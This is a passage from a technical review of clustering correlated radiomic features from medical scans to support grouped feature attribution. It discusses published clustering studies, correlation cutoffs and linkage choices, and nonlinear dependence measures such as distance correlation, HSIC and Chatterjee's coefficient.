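High consensus does not prove that clusters exist. In *M3C*, John, Watson and colleagues (2020) simulated data that contained no clusters, yet a common score for the stability of the consensus matrix kept improving as the number of clusters rose to ten, the largest they tried. They therefore compare the score with scores from simulated patients who have the same correlations between genes but do not form clusters. With this test, they found no significant evidence of clusters in a lupus dataset and a breast cancer dataset, although earlier researchers had reported seven subtypes in each. The test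 cannot be applied unchanged to clusters of features, because the simulated data would preserve the correlations that define them. A more suitable reference would be simulated features whose correlations fade gradually, with no gaps between groups.

### Clusters in lung and head-and-neck tumours

Parmar, Leijenaar and colleagues (2015), in *Radiomic feature clusters and Prognostic Signatures*, extracted 440 features of intensity, shape and texture, many of them recomputed after filtering the image, from the computed tomography (CT) scans of 878 patients in four Dutch cohorts. They clustered the features using 422 patients with lung cancer and 136 with head-and-neck cancer, and kept another 225 lung and 95 head-and-neck patients for testing. They used Ward linkage with $1-r$ as the distance, resampled 10,000 times, and chose the number of clusters with the highest median consensus from the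 plausible options. This gave 11 clusters of 16 to 65 features for lung cancer and 13 clusters of 8 to 93 features for head-and-neck cancer.

Most clusters were stable, but the features in many of them were not tightly correlated. Ten of the 11 lung clusters had a consensus of at least 0.75, but only four of those ten had a mean correlation of at least 0.75 between their features. The other six had mean correlations between 0.5 and 0.75. The remaining lung cluster had a consensus of 0.41 and a mean correlation of 0.14. Two of the head-and-neck clusters also had low mean correlations, of 0.12 and 0.04.

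Loose clusters arise because the procedure assigns every feature to a cluster, including features that resemble no others. The cluster with a mean correlation of 0.04 still had a consensus of 0.65, so its members were grouped together in most runs, perhaps only because they were far from everything else. Features this weakly correlated are not redundant enough to justify a shared score. Analysts grouping features for attribution should check the correlations inside each cluster as well as its consensus, and score the members of the loosest clusters separately.

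To test the clusters on new patients, Parmar and colleagues clustered the features again in each test cohort, using the same settings, and compared the results with the original clusters. They measured agreement with the Rand statistic, the share of feature pairs that are together in both clusterings or apart in both. It was 0.92 for both cancers, higher than expected by chance (permutation test, p < 0.001).

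The figure of 0.92 is less impressive than it looks. Parmar and colleagues give no chance level, but a rough one is easy to calculate. With 11 clusters of equal size, a random clustering puts a given pair together about one time in 11, so two unrelated clusterings agree on a share of

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{11}\right)^2+\left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^2=\tfrac{101}{121}\approx 0.83$$

of the pairs, mostly because both keep the pair apart. The observed agreement thus covers only about half the distance from chance to perfection. The real clusters differed in size, which lowers the chance level somewhat, so the true position is probably a little better than that. Monti and colleagues used the adjusted Rand index, which makes this correction and equals 0 for chance agreement.

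The clusters also differed between the two cancers. Parmar and colleagues measured the overlap between two clusters as the number of features they share divided by the number that belong to either. One lung cluster matched a head-and-neck cluster almost exactly, with an overlap of 0.98. Four other pairs overlapped at about 0.65, and every remaining pair was below 0.5. Both clusters in the nearly identical pair were tight, but two of the four tight lung clusters had no counterpart above 0.5. Using groups from one disease to explain a model for another would therefore be risky.

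Finally, the researchers built survival models from the medoids, the feature in each cluster with the highest average correlation with the rest. They scored the models by the concordance index, which is the chance that a model correctly orders two patients by survival. Guessing gives 0.5. On new lung patients, the model built from lung medoids scored 0.61 and the one built from head-and-neck medoids scored 0.56. On new head-and-neck patients, the head-and-neck model scored 0.63 and the lung model 0.57. Medoids also predicted tumour stage well for head-and-neck cancer, with an area under the curve of 0.80 (guessing again gives 0.5), but only reached 0.64 for lung cancer. The researchers did not compare these models with ones fitted to all 440 features, so we can't tell from these results how much predictive information the clustering discarded.

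### Named clusters in heart scans

In *Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Radiomics Reveal Differential Impact of Sex, Age*, Raisi-Estabragh, Jaggi and colleagues (2021) used clusters to summarize results instead of discarding features, which is closer to what attribution requires. They took 237 features from heart scans in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They clustered the features using data from healthy participants, again with Ward linkage on $1-r$ and consensus clustering, and named each cluster after the features in it. Then they estimated how each feature varied with sex, age and conditions such as high blood pressure, and averaged the estimates within each cluster.

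| Cluster | Example features | Consensus | Mean coefficient, male sex | Mean coefficient, high blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Volume, surface area | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Shape | Elongation, sphericity | 0.96 | −0.28 | −0.04 |
| Local dimness | Low grey-level emphasis | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Global intensity | Mean brightness, energy | 0.70 | −0.24 | −0.07 |
| Local uniformity | Uniformity, large-area emphasis | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
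| Global variance | Variance, contrast | 0.51 | −0.90 | −0.14 |

The researchers describe the consensus as high for all but one of the six clusters, but only three qualify as high under the 0.75 threshold that Parmar and colleagues used.

The cluster names make the results easy to read, but a cluster can contain features that its name doesn't describe. The shape cluster, for example, also contains features that measure the variance of brightness. This cluster's average association with diabetes was almost zero, although 17 of its 39 features were significantly associated with the disease. In the size cluster, 23 of the 43 features were significantly associated with high blood pressure, but the average was zero because some associations were positive and others negative. Summed attribution scores can cancel in the same way, so a group with a score near zero may contain features with large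 scores of opposite sign.

### Settings that change the clusters

In the table, the local uniformity and global variance clusters have almost opposite coefficients for age (−0.05 and 0.07) and smoking (0.06 and −0.06), though not for diabetes. A heart muscle with uniform brightness should have little variance, so the two clusters may partly measure one property with opposite signs. A distance of $1-r$ cannot group such features. If uniformity and variance have a correlation of −0.95, their distance is 1.95, which is close to the maximum, whereas with $1-|r|$ it is 0.05.

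For attribution, $1-|r|$ is usually the better choice, because training can shift weight between uniformity and variance just as it can between near-copies, except that the two weights have opposite signs. Signed distances such as $1-r$ are useful when the next step averages feature values within a cluster, because negatively correlated features would cancel, but reversing the sign of one of them also prevents this. The formula that turns $1-r$ into a squared distance fails for $1-|r|$ when correlations are negative, which is a reason to use average or complete linkage with $1-|r|$ instead of Ward.

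The choice between Pearson's and Spearman's coefficient matters even when two features determine each other exactly. The volume of a spherical tumour is proportional to the cube of its diameter, so their Spearman correlation is 1. If the diameters are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, their Pearson correlation is only 0.92, and a Pearson filter at 0.95 would keep both. Which coefficient is better depends partly on the model. A decision tree splits patients by whether a value lies above or below a threshold, so it can use volume and diameter interchangeably, and Spearman's coefficient reflects this. A linear model cannot replace one with the other without changing its predictions, so Pearson's is more relevant there. Both coefficients can miss strong relations that rise and then fall.

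The cutoff has a large effect on the number of clusters. Noortman and colleagues averaged the absolute Spearman correlations from their five PET cohorts of 35 to 206 patients each, then clustered the features using these averages. At a cutoff of 0.9, there were 35 clusters, so 70 of the 105 features, or two-thirds, were redundant by this standard. At 0.7, the 105 features formed only 15 clusters. The largest cluster at 0.9 contained 38 features, including 13 of the 18 intensity features and 15 of the 22 features computed from neighbouring grey levels.

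Published cutoffs cover about this whole range. The *Reference Manual of MEDiml* (2026), which documents a radiomics software package, treats pairs above 0.7 as redundant, Lecler and colleagues used 0.9, and the rectal cancer study used 0.95. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Radiomics for Improved Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma Prognostication* describes choosing the cutoff by how accurately a model predicts the outcome from one feature per cluster. Such a cutoff may not suit an explanation, because splitting two near-copies into separate clusters hardly affects accuracy but can completely change which of them gets the credit. Repeating the analysis at two or three cutoffs will at least show which groups depend on the cutoff.

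Even with a fixed cutoff, a cluster can contain features that barely correlate, because correlation does not carry over from one pair to the next. If $a$ and $b$ have a correlation of 0.8, and so do $b$ and $c$, then the correlation between $a$ and $c$ can be as low as

$$r_{ab}r_{bc}-\sqrt{(1-r_{ab}^2)(1-r_{bc}^2)}=0.64-0.36=0.28.$$

The formula follows from the fact that the correlation between two standardized features is the cosine of the angle between their columns. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. If two features each have a correlation of 0.8 with a third, the angle between them can be as large as 74 degrees, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.28. Longer chains allow even lower correlations, and four links of 0.9 each can connect two features that are uncorrelated.

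Single linkage permits such chains because one close pair is enough to join two clusters. Noortman and colleagues used it, so the features in their cluster of 38 need not all have correlations above 0.9 with each other. Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues linked every pair of lung nodule features with a correlation above 0.75, so their 75 sets can also contain pairs below the threshold. Average linkage limits chains but guarantees only the average correlation between the clusters it joins. Complete linkage prevents chains, since a cut at 0.2 ensures a correlation of at least 0.8 for every pair in a cluster. However, it produces more and smaller clusters, and it can put near-copies in different clusters.

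Pooling cohorts can also hide a weak correlation. Noortman and colleagues point out that if two features have a correlation of 0.99 in four cohorts and 0.6 in the fifth, their average correlation is still above 0.9. An explanation for the fifth cohort would then group them together, even though the model could easily use them differently there.

### What the features in a cluster have in common

It is tempting to treat a tight cluster as several measurements of one hidden property, such as the true size of a tumour or the patchiness of its tissue. The review *Reproducibility and interpretability in radiomics* (2025) describes correlated features in much this way, as noisy and incomplete versions of information that the scan does not show directly. The simplest mathematical form of the idea is the one-factor model:

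$$x_i=\lambda_i z+\sqrt{1-\lambda_i^2}\;\varepsilon_i$$

Here $z$ is the hidden property, $\varepsilon_i$ is noise that affects only feature $i$, and all these variables are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The loading $\lambda_i$ is the correlation between feature $i$ and $z$. Two features are related only through $z$, so their correlation is the product of their loadings, $\lambda_i\lambda_j$.

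Two features that each correlate at 0.9 with the hidden property therefore correlate at only 0.81 with each other. A cutoff of 0.9 would separate them, even though both measure that property well. To pass that cutoff, two equally good features must each correlate at about 0.95 with the hidden property. Measurement error lowers these correlations, so a cluster can break up merely because its features are hard to measure.

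The model can also be tested. If one hidden property with independent noise explains all the correlations among $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the loadings are positive, then the correlation between $a$ and $c$ is at least the product of the other two. If those are both 0.8, it must be at least 0.64. A correlation of 0.28 between $a$ and $c$ is still mathematically possible, but one such property couldn't explain it, so a cluster containing all three features would mix at least two kinds of information.

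Features can form a tight cluster without sharing a single cause. For example, a tumour might have six regions whose brightness levels vary independently, and six features that each average the brightness of a different set of five regions. Any two features have four regions in common, so their correlation is 4/5, or 0.8, even though no region contributes to all six features. A model with one shared factor and loadings of 0.89 gives exactly the same correlations, so no analysis of the correlations alone can distinguish the two explanations. The tumour's overall brightness would summarize the cluster well, but it would be an average of separate causes.

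Even when correlated features share a real cause, that cause need not be biological. Noortman and colleagues found similar patterns of correlation in five kinds of tumour, including in a cohort scanned on a single machine, and suggest that the correlations come more from the formulas used to calculate the features than from the tumours. For example, entropy, a measure of how varied the brightness values are, correlated strongly with the highest tracer uptake in every cohort. The software divides brightness into steps of fixed width, so a tumour with a higher maximum tends to cover more steps, which raises its entropy. Parmar and colleagues found clusters that differed between cancers, which suggests that formulas do not explain everything, though some of those differences may come from the loose clusters and the small cohorts.

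Features may also be correlated because of how the reader outlines the tumour. A generous outline increases volume, surface area and diameter together, so their errors are correlated, contrary to the model's assumption of independent noise. What looks like a hidden property of the tumour may therefore partly reflect how the reader draws outlines. Comparing outlines by several readers, as Lecler and colleagues did, shows how large this effect is.

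An analyst can score a group without knowing why its features overlap, because credit can shift between near-copies whatever the reason. Calling the group "tumour heterogeneity" is a stronger claim, and it needs evidence from outside the correlations, such as tissue samples, that the features measure heterogeneity.

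## Dependence that correlation-based clusters miss

A correlation matrix describes all the dependence among features only in special cases, such as when the features are jointly normal. Jointly normal features are all independent if every pair has a correlation of zero. For other distributions, features can be independent in every pair without being independent as a set, as *Unsupervised Variable Selection for Ultrahigh-Dimensional Clustering Analysis* (2024) notes. Radiomic features are often far from normal, since a few tumours are much larger than the rest, but correlation remains the usual basis for grouping. Other fields use it too. For example, *Machine learning reveals common features of unconventional superconductors with high transition temperatures* (August 2026) grouped 147 descriptors of materials by $1-|r|$ to make them easier to interpret.

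If two dependent features end up in different clusters, retraining can move credit from one cluster to the other. Varying the clusters separately also creates combinations of values that no patient has. Some guarantees for group scores assume that the groups are independent, and dependence between clusters violates that assumption.

### Relations that only rise or only fall

Spearman's coefficient captures any relation that only rises or only falls, while Pearson's can miss much of it. For the volume and diameter of spherical tumours, Pearson's coefficient was 0.92 with evenly spread diameters, and skewed sizes lower it further. Suppose the logarithm of the diameter is normally distributed with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.5, so that 95% of tumours have between 0.4 and 2.7 times the median diameter. The correlation is then

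$$r=\frac{e^{3\sigma^2}-1}{\sqrt{(e^{\sigma^2}-1)(e^{9\sigma^2}-1)}}\approx 0.72.$$

A cutoff of 0.8 on Pearson's coefficient would put diameter and volume in different clusters. A tree model can use either one, so diameter could be rated important in one training run and volume in the next. Spearman's coefficient for the pair is still 1, so clustering on it would group them together. Taking logarithms of both features before computing Pearson's coefficient also works, because log volume is a linear function of log diameter.

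### Relations that change direction

Neither coefficient is reliable when a relation rises and then falls. For example, suppose each tumour consists of dark tissue with brightness 0 and bright tissue with brightness 1, and a share $p$ of it is bright. Its brightness has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$, which peaks when half the tumour is bright. The mean therefore determines the variance exactly, but both correlations between them are zero if $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across patients.

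The effect on attribution is easiest to calculate when $X_1$ is standard normal and $X_2=X_1^2$. Both correlations are zero, as they are for the uniformly distributed $x$ and its square, so a correlation-based method places the two features as far apart as independent ones.

Now take the model $f=X_2$. The conditional value function gives

$$v(\varnothing)=\mathbb{E}[X_2]=1,\quad v(\{1\})=x_1^2=x_2,\quad v(\{2\})=x_2,\quad v(\{1,2\})=x_2.$$

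Whichever feature arrives first changes the expected prediction from 1 to $x_2$, and the other adds nothing. Each feature is first in half of the orders, so

$$\phi_1=\phi_2=\frac{x_2-1}{2}.$$

The marginal rule gives $X_1$ a score of 0 and $X_2$ the full $x_2-1$. To get there, it combines the patient's $x_1$ with values of $X_2$ from other patients, and almost all of these pairs are impossible. That does no harm here, since the model ignores $X_1$, but other models can make the same predictions for every real patient. For any number $c$, the model

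$$f_c=X_2+c\,(X_2-X_1^2)$$

equals $X_2$ on all real data, because the bracket is always zero. Its marginal scores are $-c(x_2-1)$ for $X_1$ and $(1+c)(x_2-1)$ for $X_2$. With $c=0$, all the credit goes to $X_2$. With $c=-1$, the model is simply $X_1^2$ and all the credit goes to $X_1$. The sum is always $x_2-1$, so a shared score would be stable, just as it is for near-copies. A correlation matrix gives the analyst no reason to compute one.

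Switching to conditional scores helps only if the estimator models the curve. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) warn that treating features as independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. An estimator that assumes jointly normal features treats $X_1$ and $X_2$ as independent because their correlation is zero. It therefore predicts $X_2=1$ whatever the value of $X_1$ and returns the marginal scores.

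The dependence is also mostly one-way. If the model is $f=X_1$, knowing $X_2$ reveals the size of $X_1$ but not its sign, so the expected prediction stays at zero. The conditional score is therefore 0 for $X_2$ and $x_1$ for $X_1$. Training cannot shift credit to $X_2$ either, because no function of $X_2$ reproduces $X_1$. Whether the two features need a shared score therefore depends on which one the model could replace with the other.

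Real data are rarely symmetric enough for the correlation to vanish. If $X_1$ has a mean of $\mu$ instead of 0, its correlation with $X_1^2$ is $2\mu/\sqrt{4\mu^2+2}$, which is 0.58 for $\mu=0.5$ and 0.82 for $\mu=1$. Two features can therefore be only moderately correlated even when one is an exact function of the other.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of two highly dependent features whose Pearson correlation is close to zero. A test based on Pearson's coefficient found no significant dependence, while a test based on the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can detect nonlinear relations, rejected independence. The paper recommends using at least one nonlinear measure alongside Pearson's coefficient. The example covers only one pair of features, and rejecting independence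 does not show that a relation is strong enough to justify a shared score.

### Dependence in the spread or in a subgroup

Sometimes one feature affects how much another varies without affecting its average. Suppose a texture feature averages 0 in both small and large tumours, but its standard deviation is 2 in small tumours, where the software has few image points to work with, and 1 in large ones. Half of the patients have small tumours. Both correlations between size and texture are zero.

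In a linear model, this kind of dependence does not affect conditional scores for texture's contribution. The expected texture is 0 whatever the size, so size gets no credit for it. Size can get credit if the model uses a threshold, for example by outputting 1 when texture exceeds 2 and 0 otherwise. Among small tumours, 16% exceed the threshold, compared with 2% of large ones. For a small tumour with a texture of 3, the conditional scores are 0.03 for size and 0.88 for texture, even though the model does not use size.

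The marginal rule's problem is worse at extreme values. A texture of 5 or more occurs in about one small tumour in 160 but only one large tumour in 3.5 million. To score size for a patient with that texture, the rule pairs it with large tumours, a combination that almost certainly never appeared in the model's training data.

Two features can also depend on each other in only some patients. If they have a correlation of 0.95 in a fifth of patients and are independent in the rest, with the same averages and spreads in both groups, their overall correlation is only 0.19. A linear model uses the same weights for everyone, so the other 80% of patients constrain those weights. A tree model can separate out the subgroup and then use either feature within it, so retraining may change the scores of only those patients.

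Opposite correlations in two groups can cancel out. If two features have a correlation of 0.9 among patients scanned on one machine and −0.9 among an equal number scanned on another, their overall correlation can be zero. An analyst who knows which machine scanned each patient can calculate the correlation separately for each machine. If the machine is also one of the model's inputs, the machine and one feature together predict the other feature, although neither does alone.

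### Three features with no dependent pair

The simplest example of such joint dependence is the earlier example of two coin tosses and their product, except that the product is now a feature instead of the target. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent, each equal to 1 or −1 with probability 1/2, and let $X_3=X_1X_2$. Every pair of features is independent, but any two determine the third.

Take the model $f=X_3$. Under the conditional rule, $v(\varnothing)$, $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{2\})$ are all zero. Every other set of features reveals $X_3$ and has the value $x_3$. The full credit goes to whichever feature completes the information:

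- $X_3$ does so unless it arrives last, which gives it four of the six orders.
- $X_1$ does so only in the order $X_2, X_1, X_3$.
- $X_2$ does so only in the order $X_1, X_2, X_3$.

The scores are therefore

$$\phi_3=\tfrac23\,x_3,\qquad \phi_1=\phi_2=\tfrac16\,x_3.$$

Two features that the model does not use, each independent of the one it does use, together get a third of the credit. Under the marginal rule, $X_3$ gets all the credit. But the model $f=X_1X_2$ makes the same predictions for all real cases, and its marginal scores are $x_3/2$ for $X_1$, $x_3/2$ for $X_2$ and 0 for $X_3$. The marginal calculation also includes all eight combinations of signs, although only four of them occur.

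Exact cases like this are contrived, but milder versions occur in radiomics. For example, the logarithm of total lesion glycolysis is the sum of log uptake and log volume. If log uptake and log volume are independent and have equal variance, each has a correlation of 0.71 with log glycolysis. A cutoff of 0.8 then puts each of the three features in its own cluster, although any two determine the third. In König and colleagues' house-price example, longitude, latitude and distance to the ocean are redundant in a similar way.

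The variance inflation factor can detect the glycolysis case. It equals $1/(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of a feature's variance explained by regressing it on all the others. A common threshold for concern is 10, which corresponds to an $R^2$ of 0.9. The factor is infinite for log glycolysis, but it is 1, the lowest possible value, for the three signs, because no weighted sum of $X_1$ and $X_2$ predicts their product. The factor is also uninformative when features outnumber patients, because a regression can then fit every feature perfectly. Parmar and colleagues, for example, clustered 440 features using 422 lung cancer patients.

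### What the nonlinear measures compute

Distance correlation compares patients in pairs. For each pair, the analyst calculates how far apart the two patients are on one feature and how far apart they are on the other. This gives two tables of distances, $a_{ij}$ and $b_{ij}$. Subtracting the row and column averages and adding back the overall average gives centred tables $A_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$, and the coefficient is

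$$\mathrm{dCor}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}^2\,\sum_{i,j}B_{ij}^2}}}.$$

It is zero in large samples only if the features are independent. Patients with $x=-1$ and $x=1$ are far apart on $x$ but identical on $x^2$. However, patients with $x$ near zero are fairly close to everyone on $x$ and stand out on $x^2$, and the centred tables retain this pattern.

HSIC does much the same calculation with similarities instead of distances. A common choice of similarity is $e^{-(x_i-x_j)^2/2s^2}$, which is near 1 for patients with close values and near 0 for patients with distant ones. The analyst has to choose the width $s$. HSIC in its usual form also has no fixed maximum, which makes it awkward to use with a clustering cutoff.

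Mutual information measures how much knowing one feature reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(X;Y)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(X,Y)}{p(X)\,p(Y)}\right].$$

Mutual information is zero only when the features are independent, and it has no upper limit. It requires estimating the joint distribution, which Molnar and colleagues say can be difficult. One variant, the maximal information coefficient, divides the scatterplot into many grids and keeps the highest normalized score.

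*A New Coefficient of Correlation* (Chatterjee, 2019) shows that the maximal information coefficient can exaggerate dependence. In a simulation of 200 points in two separate round clouds, the coefficient was 1.00, its highest possible value, even though the features were unrelated within each cloud. Pearson's coefficient would also be high, at about 0.86. Pooling imaging data from two scanners with different calibrations could produce the same pattern, and switching from Pearson's coefficient to a nonlinear measure wouldn't solve the problem.

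Chatterjee's own coefficient measures how close one feature is to being a function of the other. The analyst sorts the patients by $x$, writes down the ranks $r_1,\dots,r_n$ of their $y$ values in that order, and adds up the jumps between neighbours to get a total $J=|r_2-r_1|+|r_3-r_2|+\dots+|r_n-r_{n-1}|$. The coefficient is

$$\xi_n=1-\frac{3J}{n^2-1}.$$

If the features are independent, the average jump is about $n/3$ ranks and the coefficient is close to 0. If $y=x^2$, neighbours in $x$ have similar values of $y$, so the jumps are about 2 ranks and the coefficient is roughly $1-6/n$. As $n$ grows, the coefficient approaches 1 if and only if $y$ is a function of $x$.

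Chatterjee's coefficient depends on which variable is being predicted. In Francis Galton's 1875 data on 700 sweet peas, the diameters of mother and daughter peas have a Pearson correlation of about 0.35. Chatterjee's coefficient is 0.11 for predicting daughters from mothers but 0.92 for predicting mothers from daughters. The second value is high because each recorded daughter diameter occurs with only one mother diameter, which Chatterjee attributes to a quirk in how the data were collected or recorded. A high value can therefore reflect an artefact instead of a biological relation.

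These coefficients are on different scales, as their large-sample values for a few simple relations show:

| Relation between two features | Pearson | Spearman | Distance correlation | Chatterjee, higher direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly normal, correlation 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Evenly spread diameter and its cube | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| $x$ evenly spread around zero, and its absolute value | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
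| Any two of the signs $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_1X_2$ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If an analyst replaced Pearson's coefficient with distance correlation but kept a cutoff of 0.8, $x$ and its absolute value would still fall in different clusters. With Chatterjee's coefficient, the same cutoff would separate noisy near-copies, because a jointly normal pair needs a Pearson correlation of 0.98 to reach 0.8. It is safer to keep Spearman's coefficient for ordinary overlap and add a nonlinear measure with its own cutoff.

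### Power and computing time with a few hundred patients

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a relation that exists. In simulations with 100 cases, close to the size of many radiomic studies, Chatterjee compared his coefficient with other tests, including distance correlation, HSIC and the maximal information coefficient. His coefficient had the highest power for W-shaped and wave-shaped relations. It had lower power than the others for straight lines, circles and relations in which only the spread of one variable changes with the other.

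Chatterjee's coefficient can also miss a weak linear relation. For a jointly normal pair with a Pearson correlation of 0.3, its large-sample value is only 0.05. Its standard deviation under independence is about $\sqrt{0.4/n}$, or 0.037 with 300 patients, so a test at the 5% level would detect the relation roughly 40% of the time, while a test of Pearson's coefficient would almost always detect it. *On the power of Chatterjee rank correlation* (2020) finds a similar disadvantage against older rank-based tests. A different estimator of the same quantity, in *Kernel Estimation Of Chatterjee's Dependence Coefficient* (2026), has substantially higher power against weak linear relations.

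Using Chatterjee's and Spearman's coefficients together covers more kinds of relation. Zhang (2023), in *On relationships between Chatterjee's and Spearman's correlation coefficients*, proves that the two coefficients are independent in large samples when the features are independent, and builds a test from the stronger of the two. In simulations, the test was sensitive to several patterns. It is still weak at detecting circular relations, because neither feature is a function of the other. *Coverage correlation* (2025) proposes a coefficient for such relations, which did better than Chatterjee's in some simulations with 1,000 cases and worse in others.

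Dependence in the spread is hard to detect with general-purpose measures. In the texture example, Chatterjee's coefficient for predicting texture from size is about 0.02, well below its standard deviation of 0.06 with 100 patients. A more targeted check is to correlate tumour size with texture's absolute distance from its average. That correlation is about 0.39 in magnitude, which 100 patients are usually enough to detect.

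Low power matters less for grouping than for discovering weak effects, because a model can swap one feature for another during training only if the two are strongly dependent. Strong relations can be detected even when every pair is tested. With 440 features there are 96,580 pairs, so a 5% test would flag about 4,800 of them by chance if all the features were independent. After a strict correction for the number of tests, Chatterjee's coefficient would need to exceed about 0.22 to be significant with 200 patients. Any relation close to a noiseless function easily exceeds that threshold.

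Computing time is rarely an obstacle at this scale. Chatterjee timed tests that shuffled the data 200 times to judge significance. With 500 cases, one pair took 0.1 seconds for distance correlation, 1.2 seconds for HSIC and 5.4 seconds for the maximal information coefficient. At those speeds, 96,580 pairs would take about 3 hours, 33 hours and 6 days. His own coefficient needs no shuffling and took 0.007 seconds, or about 11 minutes for all pairs in one direction. Its running time for $n$ cases grows in proportion to $n\log n$, compared with $n^2$ for distance correlation and HSIC. Clustering needs only the coefficients, so the slower methods can skip the shuffles, which take most of their time.

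### Building clusters from nonlinear measures

Any of these coefficients can replace correlation in hierarchical clustering once the analyst converts it to a distance. *Quantification and Decomposition of Uncertainty Using Sliced-Normal Distribution* (2026) uses distance correlation to group variables for a model of their joint distribution. Because the groups are only approximately independent, it then adds terms for the dependence that remains between them.

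Checking such clusters by resampling requires care with Chatterjee's coefficient. Raviv, in *Correlation and correlation structure (7)*, quotes a published finding that the standard bootstrap, which draws patients with replacement, does not generally work for it. A bootstrap sample contains many repeated patients, and the copies end up next to each other after sorting, so the jumps between them are zero. About 37% of the jumps are zero as a result, which gives two independent features a coefficient of about 0.37 instead of 0. Drawing 80% of the patients without replacement, as in consensus clustering, avoids the duplicates.

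Ferrettini, Escriva and colleagues (2021), in *Coalitional Strategies for Efficient Individual Prediction Explanation*, compared several ways of forming groups, but they wanted to approximate each feature's Shapley value quickly by considering only combinations within the same group. They formed groups using Spearman correlations, variance inflation factors, and principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of features that capture most of the variance. They also tried reverse versions of the first two, which put weakly related features together. They tested these methods on 243 datasets with at most nine features, using a random forest and a support vector machine for each dataset.

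Reverse variance inflation came closest to the full Shapley values but was the slowest of the four shortlisted methods. Principal component analysis was the fastest but less accurate, and the two Spearman versions balanced speed and accuracy. Much of the difference came from group size, because reverse variance inflation formed the largest groups and left out the fewest combinations of features. When the researchers allowed each method the same share of all combinations, principal component analysis performed very well.

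The success of the reverse groupings is not a reason to use them to repair divided credit, because they separate the features that share credit. The comparison also leaves nonlinear dependence largely untested. Principal component analysis and variance inflation detect only linear relations, and Spearman's coefficient adds only monotonic ones. None of them would group $x$ with $x^2$ when $x$ is symmetric around zero.

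### Searching for joint dependence

Even a flexible measure cannot detect the product of signs if it compares only two features at a time, because each pair is independent. The test has to include all three features. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020), in *Explaining the data or explaining a model?*, simulated 10,000 cases of an equivalent example, in which a target is 1 when exactly one of two binary features is 1. Pearson's coefficient, distance correlation and HSIC were all zero between the target and either feature alone. Between the target and the two features together, distance correlation was 0.53 and HSIC was 0.32. A version of HSIC can also test whether any number of features are jointly independent.

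The difficulty is deciding which sets to test. Among 440 features there are about 14 million sets of three, and a few hundred patients are too few for that many tests unless the relations are very strong. The analyst can use feature definitions to make a shorter list, testing sets in which the software calculates one feature from the other two, as with total lesion glycolysis.

Another approach is to measure distances between whole clusters. Fuchs and Wang (2023), in *Hierarchical variable clustering based on the predictive strength between random vectors*, do this with an existing extension of Chatterjee's coefficient, a measure $\kappa(B\mid A)$ of how well the features in cluster $A$ predict those in cluster $B$. One of the distances they recommend is

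$$d(A,B)=\bigl(1-\kappa(B\mid A)\bigr)\bigl(1-\kappa(A\mid B)\bigr),$$

which is zero if either cluster completely determines the other. It would join $x$ and $x^2$ immediately. Their alternative averages the two directions and is zero only if each cluster determines the other. The product is the better choice for finding features that a model could replace, because replacement in one direction is enough to move credit.

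They illustrate the advantage with independent standard normal features $X_1$ and $X_2$, together with $X_3=X_1/2+X_2$ and $X_4$, which is $X_2$ plus independent noise. All the methods they compared first joined $X_2$ and $X_3$. Single, average and complete linkage then added $X_4$, which is closer than $X_1$ to each of them. The method that uses the distance between whole clusters added $X_1$ instead, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ together determine $X_3$. All the relations in this example are linear, so the mistake comes from linkage rules that use only pairwise distances.

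Even this method can miss the product of signs, because it builds clusters from the bottom up. At the start, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are all at the maximum distance of 1 from each other. If the data contain other features, the algorithm first joins any pair that is even slightly dependent, and it can detect the relation only if two of the signs happen to end up in the same cluster.

Scores that adjust each feature for its neighbours have a similar limitation. *MCIR* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) scores a feature by the information it adds about the model's output beyond a small set of strongly dependent neighbours. The set is small because estimates of conditional mutual information are sensitive to the sample size and the number of neighbours. The score's advantage was clearest when the researchers added near-duplicates to the data, and results on real data were mixed. If an analyst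 chose the neighbours using pairwise measures, $X_3$ would have none and would look irreplaceable, although $X_1$ and $X_2$ together replace it exactly.

Learning algorithms also have trouble finding such relations, which limits the harm. A decision tree gains nothing by splitting on $X_1$ alone, so with hundreds of other features available it would usually use $X_3$ directly, and the other two would seldom receive credit. Boosted trees learned the two-feature example from Fryer and colleagues perfectly, but their built-in importance score gave all the credit to one feature or the other, though both matter equally. Milder joint redundancy, such as that between uptake, volume and glycolysis, is probably the greater risk in radiomics. Glycolysis is correlated with each of the other two strongly enough for training to find a partial substitute, but too weakly for a strict cutoff to put them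 in one cluster.

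## Replacing each cluster with one input

The most common way to handle redundant features in radiomics is to reduce each cluster to a single input, fit a new model to these inputs and explain that model. In the earlier example, a tumour's volume scored 3 in one training run and 1.5 in another. If the analyst drops surface area and refits, volume scores about 3 in every run, ahead of texture at 2, because the model no longer splits the weight between two near-copies. But the scores now describe a different model, and the remaining input may carry less information than the cluster did.

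### Ways to summarize a cluster

The simplest summary of a cluster is a single feature kept as its representative. It can be the medoid (as in the survival models of Parmar and colleagues), the feature with the least skewed distribution, or the one most strongly associated with the outcome. This feature keeps its original definition and units, and nobody has to compute the discarded features for new patients.

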